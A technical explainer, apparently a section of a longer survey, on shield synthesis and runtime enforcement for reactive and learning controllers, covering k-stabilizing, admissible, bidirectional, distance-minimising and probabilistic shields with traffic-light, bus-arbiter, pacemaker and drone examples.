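The 2017 version shows this for a traffic light without ambulances. The controller's second output is gg, and the table compares two possible corrections.

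| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield that corrects gg to rg | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield that corrects gg to rr | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

After rg, the controller's gr at step 3 would break rule 3, so the first shield has to intervene again. After rr, gr is legal, and the second shield returns control immediately. Correcting gg to gr would also have worked in this run, but only because the controller continued with gr. If it had continued with rg, the shield would have needed a second correction.

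Bloem and colleagues measure the difference by a number k. A k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after a wrong output, including the step of the error. The shield that chooses rr has k = 1, and the one that chooses rg needs k = 2. There are other measures of small deviations, but k strictly limits how long an otherwise correct controller can lose control after one mistake.

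### Why the shield tracks several guesses

After a wrong output, the shield still has to judge whether the controller's next outputs are correct. The safety automaton provides no starting point for this, because the wrong output would have taken it out of the winning region. Judging the controller by what the lamps actually show would sometimes count its output as wrong because of the shield's choice.

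For example, suppose both roads have red, the controller outputs gg, and the shield corrects this to gr. The controller then outputs rg. This is illegal after gr, so the shield must intervene, and it might count a second error. But if the gg was a corrupted rg, the controller has correctly kept the farm road green, and the only error was the first one.

Bloem and colleagues therefore assume that the controller should have produced one of the legal outputs, and their shield tracks every state those outputs would have led to. After gg in state B, the candidate states are H, F and B. Each later output rules out the candidates in which it would be wrong. The shield records another error only if an output is wrong in every remaining candidate, an approach they call "innocent until proved guilty".

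The shield must be able to return control within k steps whichever candidate was right, so it has to choose a correction that works for all of them. At the traffic light, that correction is rr, because the lamps can change from rr to any setting that is legal for the current input.

### Building the shield in five steps

The construction in the 2015 paper combines all of this into one larger safety game. The construction takes as input a set of safety automata, one for each rule. Engineers can separate any rules they already know the controller satisfies from those it might break.

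1. The violation monitor reads the controller's inputs and outputs. To build it, the algorithm first computes the winning region for the rules that the controller might break. It then applies a subset construction, which replaces single states with sets of states, so that one state of the monitor can represent several guesses. Finally, it adds a counter c, which starts at 0, jumps to k after a wrong output and falls by one in each later step until it reaches 0 again. If another error occurs while c is greater than 1, the monitor enters a special fail-safe state and stays there.
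2. The validity monitor checks the rules that the controller supposedly satisfies. It has one extra bit, which records whether the controller has left the winning region for these rules. Once this happens, the shield no longer has to guarantee anything. This step is optional, and in the 2015 experiments the list of such rules was always empty.
3. The deviation monitor has two states, which record whether the shield's last output was the same as the controller's.
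4. The product game runs the three monitors alongside the safety automaton for all the rules. The violation and validity monitors read the controller's output, while the safety automaton reads the shield's output, because the lamps show only the latter.
5. The algorithm solves the game with the same kind of backward calculation as before and turns the winning strategy into a finite-state machine, which is the shield. If no winning strategy exists, it increases k by one and tries again, starting from k = 1.

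In the product game, the opponent picks the controller's output as well as the input from the environment. The shield sees both and then picks its own output. As long as the assumptions from step 2 hold, a state is safe if it meets two conditions:

- the outputs that reach the lamps have broken no rule;
- if c = 0, the shield's last output was the same as the controller's.

The second condition prevents the shield from taking over permanently. Otherwise, the shield could win the game by showing rr forever. The shield must copy the controller except during a recovery period, and it must do so without ever leaving the winning region. The second condition no longer applies in the fail-safe state.

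### What the fail-safe mode gives up

The fail-safe mode relies on errors being rare. After a second error during a recovery period, the shield enters this mode permanently, even if the controller works perfectly from then on. It still enforces every rule, but it no longer has to limit its deviations. At the traffic light, the shield could then show red in all directions forever without breaking a rule. In the original construction, the shield can enter fail-safe mode only if k is at least 2, because with k = 1 each recovery period ends before the next error.

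In return, the violation monitor is usually smaller, since it doesn't have to track guesses through a series of errors, and some specifications have a k-stabilizing shield only with this mode. But the mode handles faults that come in bursts, such as interference on a wire, poorly. *DCSYNTH* (2017) criticises k-stabilizing shields for this weakness and describes burst-error shields, which follow the controller again whenever its output meets the specification.

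The criticism applies mainly to shields with the fail-safe mode. The 2015 paper mentions a variant that restarts the counter after another error, and the 2017 version makes the fail-safe mode optional. Without it, the shield can recover from any number of errors, but each recovery may take longer. Removing the mode raised the smallest possible k from 1 to 5 for one set of rules for a bus arbiter, which decides which chip component may use a shared connection. Bloem and colleagues concluded from their arbiter experiments that the fail-safe mode's faster synthesis was not worth the loss of recovery.

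### Two bugs at the traffic light

Bloem and colleagues tested a 1-stabilizing shield for the three traffic light rules on a controller with two planted bugs. One is the direct switch from rg to gr at step 7. The other is that when an ambulance approaches (p = 1), the controller turns the highway red but not the farm road. This bug is easy to miss because the farm road is red most of the time anyway. At step 1 of the same run, an ambulance approaches and the controller correctly shows rr.

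The table shows the part of the run that contains both errors. The third column lists the states that the violation monitor tracks as possible before each output.

| Step | p | Possible states | Controller's output | Lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | F | rg | rg |
| 7 | 0 | F | gr (wrong) | rr |
| 8 | 0 | F, B | gr | gr |
| 9 | 0 | H | gr | gr |
| 10 | 0 | H | rr | rr |
| 11 | 0 | B | rr | rr |
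| 12 | 1 | B | rg (wrong) | rr |
| 13 | 0 | B | rr | rr |

At step 7, the farm road has a green light, so the legal outputs are rg and rr. The monitor therefore continues from both F and B. The shield chooses rr because it must be able to return control in the next step. If it kept rg, the controller's gr at step 8 would force another deviation.

At step 8, gr is legal from B but not from F, so the monitor drops F and moves to H, and the shield copies the controller's output. The shield could also have copied rg, which is legal from both candidates, if the controller had output that instead.

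At the second error, an ambulance is approaching and rr is the only legal output, so the monitor has only one candidate, B, after step 12. The shield changes two outputs in the whole run, one for each bug.

The controller does not always regain control so smoothly, because it doesn't receive the shield's correction. In another test, Bloem and colleagues attached a shield to a bus arbiter that had to complete a four-beat transfer before starting the next one. A bug made the arbiter count one beat too many, so it tried to start a new transfer too early. The shield blocked the start signal, but the arbiter's internal counter ran as if the transfer had begun, and the arbiter didn't send another start signal until the counter finished. The shield enforced the rule throughout and changed only one output, but the bus stood idle for several steps.

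### When no finite k exists

For some rules, no shield is guaranteed to return control. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two output bits, o₁ and o₂. The controller must either output o₁ = 1 and o₂ = 0 at every step, or output o₁ = 0 at every step. Its first output therefore commits it permanently to one of two modes.

Suppose that the controller starts with o₁ = 1 and o₂ = 1, which fits neither mode. The shield has to choose one:

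- If the shield chooses o₁ = 1 and o₂ = 0, the controller may output o₁ = 0 from then on. The lasting commitment to the first mode forces the shield to override every one of these outputs.
- If the shield chooses o₁ = 0, the controller may output o₁ = 1 and o₂ = 0 from then on, and the shield must again override it forever.

In both cases, the controller made only one mistake. Its later outputs are consistent with one of the guesses, so the violation monitor never records a second error, and the deviation exceeds every finite k. The traffic light avoids this problem because its rules allow a return to rr at any time, whereas this specification has no neutral output that keeps both modes possible.

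A shield can still satisfy the specification by choosing either mode and keeping to it, but it cannot guarantee that the controller will ever regain control.

The procedure that tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on cannot detect this situation, because a failure at one value of k does not show whether a larger one would work. An appendix to the 2015 paper therefore replaces the safety game with a Büchi game, in which the system must visit certain states infinitely often. The shield wins if it obeys the rules and every recovery period ends. If it has no winning strategy, no finite k works. Otherwise, the calculation also yields a k that works, and the method in the 2017 version finds the smallest.

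This settled some of the earlier results. In 2015, the tool had exceeded its one-hour limit on three of nine sets of arbiter rules, which Bloem and colleagues linked to the number of states and signals. The 2017 version reports that no k-stabilizing shield exists for exactly these three sets. For such cases, it offers "admissible" shields, which still enforce the rules but rely on the controller's cooperation to end a recovery.

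### Why the controller can remain a black box

None of the five steps uses the controller's source code or a model of its behaviour. The opponent in the product game may choose any output at any step, so a winning strategy for the shield works against every possible controller. If the engineers have listed rules that the controller already satisfies, the strategy works against every controller that satisfies them. Bloem and colleagues call the result a generic shield.

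This is the main difference from the two established ways of making a reactive system correct.

| Method | What the engineers must supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A model of the controller and its environment, and a property | A proof that the property always holds, or a counterexample |
| Synthesis of the whole controller | A model of the environment and a complete specification | A new controller that satisfies the specification, if one exists |
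| Shield synthesis | The critical rules, and a model of the environment where the rules depend on it | A component that makes any controller obey the rules |

Model checking is difficult when the controller is large, and impossible when a supplier provides the controller without its source code. Brenguier and colleagues point out that synthesis needs a model of the system's environment but not of the system itself. But synthesising the whole controller requires a specification of everything engineers want from it, and Bloem and colleagues observe that writing one can be as hard as building the controller.

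A synthesis tool given only the three critical rules could return a controller that shows rr forever. A shield can work with the same incomplete specification because it copies the existing controller's output whenever it can.

The computation needed to synthesize a shield therefore depends on the rules and not on the size of the controller, although it can grow exponentially with the number of states in the rules' automata. Engineers can also replace the controller without building a new shield. Bloem and colleagues suggest certifying the system by checking the shield, or the procedure that generates it, instead of the much larger controller. Their tool can pass a finished shield to a model checker to be checked.

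A generic shield must also work with unrealistic controllers. In the example with two modes, a real controller might never start with the faulty output, but the mere possibility rules out every finite k. If the engineers can prove that the controller never produces this output, they can add that fact to the rules the controller already satisfies, and the product game no longer has to account for the output. The shield's guarantee then depends on that fact being true.

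## Where should the wrapper sit, and may it change inputs as well as outputs?

The shields in the previous section sit between the controller and the lamps. They read both the controller's input and its output, but can change only the output. A wrapper can also sit in front of the controller, or on both sides of it, and change what the controller reads. The placement determines what the controller must be able to do and which policies the wrapper can guarantee.

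### Before or after the controller

*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) defines two basic placements. A post-shield comes after the controller and replaces its output if necessary. A pre-shield comes before the controller and gives it a list of safe outputs to choose from.

Both can use the same set. If W is the winning region, the safe outputs in state q for input i are

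S(q, i) = { o : δ(q, i, o) ∈ W }.

A post-shield checks whether the controller's output is in S(q, i), while a pre-shield gives the controller S(q, i) before it chooses an output. For the traffic light, S(q, i) is {rg, rr} when the farm road has green and no ambulance is near, and it shrinks to {rr} when an ambulance approaches.

A post-shield must guarantee that the policy holds and deviate from the controller's outputs only when necessary. A pre-shield must offer the controller every safe output and no unsafe ones.

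A post-shield works with any controller whose output it can intercept. A pre-shield needs a controller that can choose from a list of safe outputs, and its guarantee holds only if the controller keeps to that list. A program that scores several options before picking one can easily skip the unsafe ones. The faulty traffic light controller computes only one output per step (gr at step 7), so somebody would have to rewrite it to choose between rg and rr.

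In return, the controller can use all its data on waiting cars and pedestrians to make that choice, and it can track which output reached the lamps. A post-shield may correct an output without notifying the controller, which is why the bus arbiter in the previous section stood idle. The shield's placement also affects how a learning controller trains.

*It's Time to Play Safe* covers systems in which the controller can act at any moment instead of in fixed steps, so it can break a rule by staying silent. In one example, a light must stay on for between one and five time units after a switch turns it on. If the light has been on for five units and the controller has sent nothing, any further delay breaks the rule. The post-shield can't tell whether a command is about to arrive, so it may send one itself. Before that limit, if no error has occurred, it can only copy the controller. A pre-shield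 can't make up for the controller's silence, because it never sends an output itself.

### An enforcer on both sides

A bidirectional enforcer intercepts the traffic in both directions. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* gives an algorithm for controllers that run in steps, or ticks. The enforcer keeps track of the current state q of the safety automaton and does the following in every tick:

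1. It reads the input x. If at least one output would be safe with x, it keeps x. Otherwise, it picks another input for which a safe output exists. The result is x′.
2. It runs the controller for one tick on x′ and receives the output y.
3. If the pair (x′, y) doesn't lead to the error state, it keeps y. Otherwise, it picks an output that is safe with x′. The result is y′.
4. It releases the pair (x′, y′) and moves the automaton to the state that this pair leads to.

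The controller remains a black box, as with a post-shield. The table compares the three placements.

| Placement | What the wrapper can change | What it needs from the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield | Outputs | An output channel that it can intercept |
| Pre-shield | The list of outputs on offer | The ability to choose from a list, and to keep to it |
| Bidirectional enforcer | Inputs and outputs | Input and output channels that it can intercept, and one run per tick |

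The enforcer must meet five requirements. Soundness, monotonicity and instantaneity, which the first section introduced, now cover inputs as well as outputs. The other two are as follows, where E(σ) is again the trace that the enforcer releases for the original trace σ:

- Transparency: if E(σ) followed by the new event (x, y) satisfies the policy, the enforcer releases (x, y) unchanged.
- Causality: the enforcer settles x′ first, using only the policy and the trace so far, and then settles y′ for that x′.

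This version of transparency is stricter than the simple one in the first section, which placed no limits on the enforcer once the original trace had violated the policy. Here, the enforcer checks each new event against the trace it has released, so it must stop interfering as soon as the controller's behaviour fits that trace.

### A and B never together, B and R never together

The paper's main example has two inputs, A and B, and one output, R. B must never occur in the same tick as A or R. These rules apply to each tick separately, so the automaton needs only one state besides the error state. In the table, 10 means A is present and B is absent.

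| Input (A, B) | Safe values of R | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 and 1 | Nothing |
| 10 | 0 and 1 | Nothing |
| 01 | 0 | Changes R to 0 if the controller outputs 1 |
| 11 | None | Replaces the input with 00, 10 or 01 before the controller runs |

If the enforcer changes the input from 11 to 01 and the controller then outputs R = 1, the enforcer also has to change the output in the same tick.

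The paper states that two one-way enforcers, one for inputs and one for outputs, cannot replace the bidirectional enforcer here. It gives no proof, but the rule about B and R shows why, assuming each enforcer reads only the traffic it edits. When the output enforcer reads R = 1, it has no information about B, so it may break the rule by letting R through when B is present or disturb a correct controller by blocking R when B is absent. The input enforcer handles B before R exists, so it could prevent the clash only by removing every B, which would also disturb correct runs.

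The problem disappears if the output enforcer also reads the inputs, as a post-shield does. An input filter followed by a post-shield could enforce this property, provided the post-shield reads the edited inputs. For rules that depend on earlier ticks, the input filter would also need the past outputs. The two components would then share one state and take turns within each tick, which effectively makes them a bidirectional enforcer.

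In *On Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues describe a different arrangement, in which each of two communicating parties has a monitor on its output side. The environment's monitor checks its messages before they arrive as inputs. This is effective, but engineers often cannot attach anything to the environment.

### What editing inputs makes enforceable

A bidirectional enforcer exists for a safety automaton if and only if every non-error state q that a trace can reach satisfies

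∃x ∃y : δ(q, x, y) ≠ error.

In other words, some input-output pair must lead to another non-error state. A shield that edits only outputs needs a winning region W that contains the initial state, and every state q in W must satisfy

∀x ∃y : δ(q, x, y) ∈ W.

The shield must have a safe output for every input, whereas the bidirectional enforcer can replace an input that has no safe output. In the example with A, B and R, the input 00 with the output R = 0 is always safe, so the enforcer's condition holds. The shield's condition fails because no output is safe for the input 11. Engineers could still use a shield if they assumed that 11 never occurs, but its guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

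Some automata fail even the weaker condition because they contain a state from which every pair leads to the error state. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* merges such states with the error state and repeats the check. The procedure stops when all remaining states pass, or when the initial state fails, which means the property is unenforceable. This is the backward calculation from the previous section with ∃x in place of ∀x. The paper treats the result as a new, stricter property because, under its transparency requirement, the enforcer could not change a pair while the original property still held, even to avoid a dead end.

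In the traffic light example with a three-step deadline, if ambulances could arrive at any time, the environment could force a violation from H₀, the state in which the car's wait begins. But if the enforcer may edit p, the calculation removes only H₂, as it would if there were no ambulances.

In B₂, the car must get green in the next step, but an approaching ambulance requires rr. No output is safe for p = 1, so the enforcer changes p to 0, which leaves rg as the only safe output. The released trace satisfies every rule because it contains no ambulance at that step, but at the crossing, the farm road gets a green light as the ambulance approaches.

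Soundness applies to the edited trace, not to what happened on the road. The controller and the check that certifies the result both use false data. Editing inputs makes more policies enforceable, but it protects the outside world only if the edited inputs describe it at least as accurately as the originals.

This can happen when a sensor fails or an attacker injects signals. *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that receives brake and cruise control inputs at the same time. The enforcer forwards the brake input and drops the cruise control input.

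However, a policy on the released trace can't express that preference. The policy "brake and cruise never together" would also hold if the enforcer dropped the brake. The preference relates the edited input to the original, so engineers have to build it into the rule for choosing edits.

The choice of replacement also matters for outputs. The 2016 algorithm picks any safe replacement, and the paper suggests filling a table in advance with one chosen at random for each situation. At the traffic light, the stored replacement for gr after a green on the farm road might be rg. The lamps would then show rg for as long as the controller kept outputting gr. Pinisetty and colleagues also define edits that change as few bits as possible. With one bit per lamp, this rule turns gr into rr, which lets the controller resume in the next step.

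Yet the smallest edit doesn't always return control soonest. The smallest edit to gg changes one bit, giving gr or rg, whereas the 1-stabilizing shield from the previous section changes both bits and outputs rr.

### The pacemaker

A pacemaker stimulates a heart that beats too slowly. Its inputs AS and VS report natural beats in the atria (the upper chambers) and the ventricles (the lower chambers), and its outputs AP and VP trigger beats there. The 2016 paper used a heart model with deliberately flawed pulses to test an enforcer that prevented AS and VS from occurring at the same time, and did the same for AP and VP. Pinisetty and colleagues extended the method to policies about timing. The right-hand column below follows from their definitions.

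| Policy | Edit that prevents a violation |
|---|---|
| P1: AP and VP never occur together | Remove one of them |
| P2: after an atrial event, a ventricular event follows within a set time | Add VP |
| P3: after a ventricular event, an atrial event follows within a set time | Add AP |
| P4: after a ventricular event, the next one comes only after a minimum time | Remove VP, or change VS to 0 |
| P5: after a ventricular event, the next one comes within a maximum time | Add VP |

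These policies are discrete timed automata, which are finite automata with integer clocks that count ticks. For P2, an atrial event starts a clock, and the automaton enters its error state if the clock passes the limit before a ventricular event, natural or paced. If the last permitted tick arrives without a ventricular event, the enforcer sets VP to 1.

A smaller example from the paper combines timing with edits to both inputs and outputs. Input A and output B must alternate, starting with A. They must never occur in the same tick, and B must follow A within five ticks.

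| Tick | A: original → edited | B: original → edited | Reason for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | No A has occurred yet |
| 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | A and B would coincide |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | A second A would come before B |
| 4 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | A second A would come before B |
| 5 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | None |

After tick 2, the trace is incomplete because B is still due. Soundness in this framework therefore requires only that the released trace have some continuation that satisfies the policy. This is strong enough because the enforcer must supply the missing event before its deadline.

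Counting in ticks also introduces a timing error of less than one tick. Pinisetty and colleagues use a 1 ms tick, and the pacemaker specification allows errors of ±5 ms. They used random simulation to find the longest reaction time because the heart model and pacemaker are black boxes. It was 583 microseconds without an enforcer, and adding the enforcers changed it negligibly.

P1 concerns only outputs, and Pinisetty and colleagues point out that an enforcer for such a policy never changes inputs. P2 also mentions natural beats, which are inputs, but the enforcer can always repair a missing beat by outputting VP. The part of the generated enforcer that handles inputs therefore does nothing, and an optimisation step removes it.

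P4, by contrast, can require the enforcer to change an input. If the heart beats naturally too soon, no output can undo the beat, so the enforcer must hide it by changing VS to 0. The trace then satisfies P4, although the heart has beaten twice in quick succession. The enforcer's clock also keeps counting from the earlier beat, so P4 may allow a paced beat very soon after the hidden one.

Hiding a signal can still be reasonable. The paper's timing diagram shows that pacemakers already ignore some natural events during refractory periods after a beat. Whether an enforcer should hide a particular early beat is a medical question, and Pinisetty and colleagues leave a full case study with physicians' input to future work.

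### Message-passing programs and the power of disabling

*Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that send and receive messages on named ports instead of running in ticks. Its policies use a safety fragment of Hennessy-Milner logic, a branching-time logic whose formulas describe everything a program could do from its current state, not just one trace. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible occurrence of action α, so [α]false forbids α.

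Their enforcer is a single component that handles all traffic to and from the program. It can affect an action in three ways, and each works differently for inputs than for outputs.

| Effect | On an output | On an input |
|---|---|---|
| Disable: the action no longer occurs | Suppress it | Refuse it, and supply a default value if the program is stuck waiting |
| Enable: the action occurs although the program cannot perform it | Insert it | Accept it from the environment and discard it |
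| Adapt: the action occurs in altered form | Change its value or port on the way out | Change its value or port on the way in |

Aceto and colleagues prove that disabling alone is enough to enforce every satisfiable formula in this logic. They first rewrite the formula so that at most one of its clauses applies to any action. The enforcer then disables an action wherever the formula forbids it and lets everything else through unchanged.

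The example is a server that should accept one request on a port, answer it once and log it before accepting another there. One faulty version waits for a start-up message before its first request, so it accepts two inputs in a row. The enforcer lets the first message in, refuses the second and supplies a default value so the server can continue. The server then answers and logs the default value, which satisfies the policy even though the client receives an answer to a request that nobody made.

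Aceto and colleagues also require "eventual transparency", which means that once the rest of the program's behaviour satisfies what remains of the policy, the enforcer must not change it. One of their enforcers fails this requirement because it suppresses even correct log entries after a single duplicate answer.

One way to compare enforcers is to count how many actions each one changes in a run. The enforcer that makes the fewest changes may need a separate rule for every possible port, which is impossible if there are infinitely many ports. If engineers list the program's input ports in advance, the automatically constructed enforcer makes the fewest changes of any correct enforcer that only disables actions.

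The result is limited because the logic excludes policies that forbid an input based on its value, since the environment chooses the value in each message. The logic also excludes policies of the form "either φ or ψ", because an enforcer observes only one run. That run may show that φ is about to fail, but not whether ψ holds on the program's other possible runs, so the enforcer risks disturbing a correct program if it intervenes and allowing a violation if it waits.

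The result also does not carry over to controllers that run in ticks. Formulas in this logic only forbid actions, so a program that does nothing satisfies every satisfiable formula. Under P2, however, doing nothing becomes a violation when the deadline passes, so the enforcer must be able to add a paced beat. Refusing an input also works only if the sender can wait. A client can resend its request later, but a natural heartbeat has already happened by the time the enforcer reads VS.

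## How much freedom does a shield leave the controller?

A shield's permissiveness is how much of the controller's own choice it leaves intact. A traffic-light shield that shows red on both roads forever keeps every rule, but it is less permissive than one that keeps the same rules by overriding the controller twice a year. In a safety game, engineers can compute the one shield that is more permissive than all other safe ones. Even that shield may block almost everything the controller tries, so some newer shields accept a small risk.

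### The most permissive shield

The previous section defined S(q, i) as the set of outputs that keep the play in the winning region W. A shield is maximally permissive if it allows exactly these outputs in every state. A safe shield cannot allow any others, because they lead to states from which the environment can force an error. It also never needs to block any output in S(q, i), because every state in W has a safe output for whatever input comes next.

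Such a shield exists because merging two safe shields always produces another safe shield. Suppose the farm road has green, no ambulance is near, and one shield allows only rg while another allows only rr. A shield that allows both is still safe, because both outputs lead to states in W, and whether a state is in W does not depend on how the play reached it. Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, compute this shield with the same kind of backward calculation as before, and note that the largest set of allowed behaviours is unique.

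Merging fails for liveness properties such as "the farm road eventually gets a green light", because a shield that allows every finite delay must also let the controller wait forever.

A shield is maximally permissive only with respect to a particular game, however, and in that game unlikely events count the same as likely ones. Suppose a relay fault could turn the farm road's lamp green at any step, with probability one in a billion. The environment could then break rule 2 by sending an ambulance at the moment of the fault. No state would be winning, so no shield would exist. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about sensors and actuators, arguing that it is too optimistic to model these components as never failing, but that a model in which they may always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

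Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how much freedom remains when a shield allows only risk-free actions. For an agent that pursued its reward without regard to safety, the shield allowed 2% of the choices in a corridor of 5 × 3 cells with some slippery cells and a pit to avoid, 21% in a drone delivery task, and 77% in a power management task.

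### When to intervene, and what to output instead

Maximal permissiveness allows a shield to intervene only when the controller's output lies outside S(q, i). A pre-shield needs no other rule, but a post-shield must also choose a replacement from S(q, i), which may contain several candidates. Shields differ in how they limit the replacement's departure from the controller's choice.

A k-stabilizing shield returns control within k steps of an error, whatever the controller does next. For some rules no finite k exists, so Bloem and colleagues developed admissible shields. When an admissible shield can force the recovery to end, it does so in the fewest steps possible. Otherwise, it picks the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the controller and the environment cooperate. To find this correction, the algorithm solves the game a second time, as if the shield could also choose the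 inputs and the controller's outputs.

In the earlier two-mode example, an admissible shield picks one mode, and the controller regains control in the next step if it continues in that mode. For the three sets of bus arbiter rules that have no k-stabilizing shield, Bloem and colleagues' admissible shields could recover in one or two steps with the controller's help, or in two to five steps without the fail-safe mode.

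Both kinds of shield count the steps they override but ignore how many bits they change in each. If every output bit controls a separate device, changing one bit may be much less disruptive than changing five. Pandya and Wakankar therefore reward a shield for each bit it leaves unchanged, so a step earns r − c if the shield changes c of its r output bits. Among the outputs that obey the rules, their algorithm keeps those with the highest total reward over the next H steps, averaged over all possible input sequences. With H = 0, it considers only the current step, which gives the burst-error shield mentioned earlier.

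They tested this on one requirement with two output bits. After each signal r, output p must stay on until output q comes on, and q must come on within five steps. They fed the shields random inputs and random controller outputs, and calculated how often the shield's output matched the controller's in the long run:

- A shield that only had to keep the requirement matched in 25% of steps, as often as two random bits agree by chance.
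- A 1-stabilizing shield matched in 71% of steps, and a 3-stabilizing one in 60%.
- Minimising the number of changed bits raised the figure to 83% with H = 0 and 86% with H = 10.

With minimisation, the algorithm produced the same shield with and without a limit on the length of recovery. Pandya and Wakankar acknowledge that random inputs are a simplistic assumption. A real controller makes far fewer errors than a random one, so the percentages are useful only for comparing shields.

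At the traffic light, changing gg to rr returns control sooner than changing it to gr, but changes one more bit. The distance-minimising shield still chooses gr when it takes later steps into account. Suppose both roads have red and there are no ambulances. If all four outputs are equally likely in the next step, the expected number of changed bits in that step is 0.5 after gr and 0.25 after rr. Over any horizon, choosing rr reduces the expected number of later changes by at most a quarter of a bit, which is less than the extra bit it changes now.

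| Shield | What it limits | Where it does better | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-stabilizing | The number of overridden steps after an error | Systems that need a firm limit, with rules that have a neutral output such as rr | May not exist |
| Admissible | The same where possible, otherwise the shortest recovery with the controller's help | Rules without a finite k, and controllers that are usually right | No limit if the controller does not cooperate |
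| Distance-minimising | The expected number of changed bits | Errors that come in bursts, and outputs whose bits control separate devices | Depends on assumed input probabilities, and gives no worst-case limit by itself |

Engineers can combine the approaches by requiring a k-stabilizing shield and then minimising the changed bits within that limit, as Pandya and Wakankar recommend.

Brief corrections can still violate a liveness property that the controller satisfies. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, an arbiter must grant exactly one of two resources after a request, but a bug makes it grant both. The shield removes one grant and returns control in the next step. If it removes the grant for resource 1 every time, nobody gets resource 1, although the arbiter keeps granting it. To prevent this, Bloem and colleagues add a second winning condition to the game: if the controller's own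 outputs satisfy a given set of liveness properties, the shield's outputs must satisfy them too.

### Allowing a small risk

Probabilistic shields replace the adversary with probabilities. The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). Let xₙ(s) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within n steps from s. It is 1 if s is bad. For every other state,

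x₀(s) = 0

xₙ(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · xₙ₋₁(s′)

The minimum means that the controller picks the safest action in every later step. The risk of taking action a now, with a horizon of h steps, is

riskₕ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′)

and the shield allows a if this risk is at most ε. With ε = 0, the shield blocks every action after which bad luck could make a violation within h steps unavoidable, so it is as strict as the safety game over that horizon. The calculation takes time proportional to the horizon and to the numbers of states and actions.

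If no action meets the limit, the shield needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either taking a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available.

Shields that tolerate some risk use a finite horizon h because even a tiny risk in each step adds up to a near-certain safety violation over unlimited time. With an infinite horizon, such a shield would be almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk. Natural choices for h are the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

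A shield can be useless if its horizon is too short. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built an environment where an agent chooses between two roads and then follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but may end in an unsafe state. With a risk limit of 5% and a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the higher-reward road and failed in 40.1% of episodes, just as it did without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it learned to take the safe road and never failed.

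### Four risky steps

The shield's limit applies to each decision separately, not to the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four decisions. In each state, the controller can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps should be at most 0.1.

Since A is always available, the smallest achievable risk is 0 in every good state. B therefore has a risk of 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it. If the controller survives, the same calculation applies in the next state, and the shield allows B again. A controller that chooses B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit.

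There are two stricter alternatives:

- The shield could allow B only if the controller has not chosen it before. This keeps the total risk at 0.1, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also penalise the controller for earlier risks that it survived.
- The shield could never allow B. This works here because A is always available. In other systems, every action carries some risk, and the same approach could block all of them even when some safe way of acting exists.

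Könighofer and colleagues choose the permissive version because it follows the safety game's principle that an action is acceptable if the controller can still meet the specification afterwards. In a safety game, following this principle at every step guarantees that the whole run meets the specification. With probabilities, it doesn't, because each step can use up the full allowance again.

### A drone in the wind

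Könighofer and colleagues also tested how ε affects reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. A drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell of the map had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The drone trained either without a shield or with a pre-shield that had a horizon of 20 steps and ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

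| Setting | Learned route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | The shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings | The most violations during training |
| ε = 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls | Faster learning and higher reward than in the other two settings |
| ε = 0 | A long detour around the building | The fewest violations, but a lower final reward |

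Violations fell as ε fell. The two shields that allowed some risk changed the route only slightly and helped the drone learn, because it spent less time on routes that were too dangerous. The shield with ε = 0 helped in the same way but also ruled out the gap between the buildings. These results come from one map, and the shields had the correct wind probabilities, so they don't show that a moderate ε generally increases reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in a grid with slippery cells, where the threshold, 0.01 or 0.001, determined how far the agent had to stay from lava.

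The threshold can also change over time. Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening it when the agent learns behaviour that takes it close to unsafe regions, and relaxing it as the agent becomes more skilled.

### Why no shield can allow every safe plan

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no shield that both keeps the total risk within the limit and leaves every safe controller alone.

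Their proof uses a system with five states. In the version with a limit of 0.5, the system first moves left or right with equal probability. On each side, one action is safe and the other certainly leads to a bad state. A controller that takes the unsafe action only on the left fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, and so does one that takes it only on the right. A shield that leaves both controllers alone must allow the unsafe action on each side, because it observes only the side the system has reached. It therefore also allows a third controller that takes the unsafe action on both sides and always fails.

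Merging two safe shields in a safety game gives another safe shield, but under probabilistic safety the merged shield can be unsafe.

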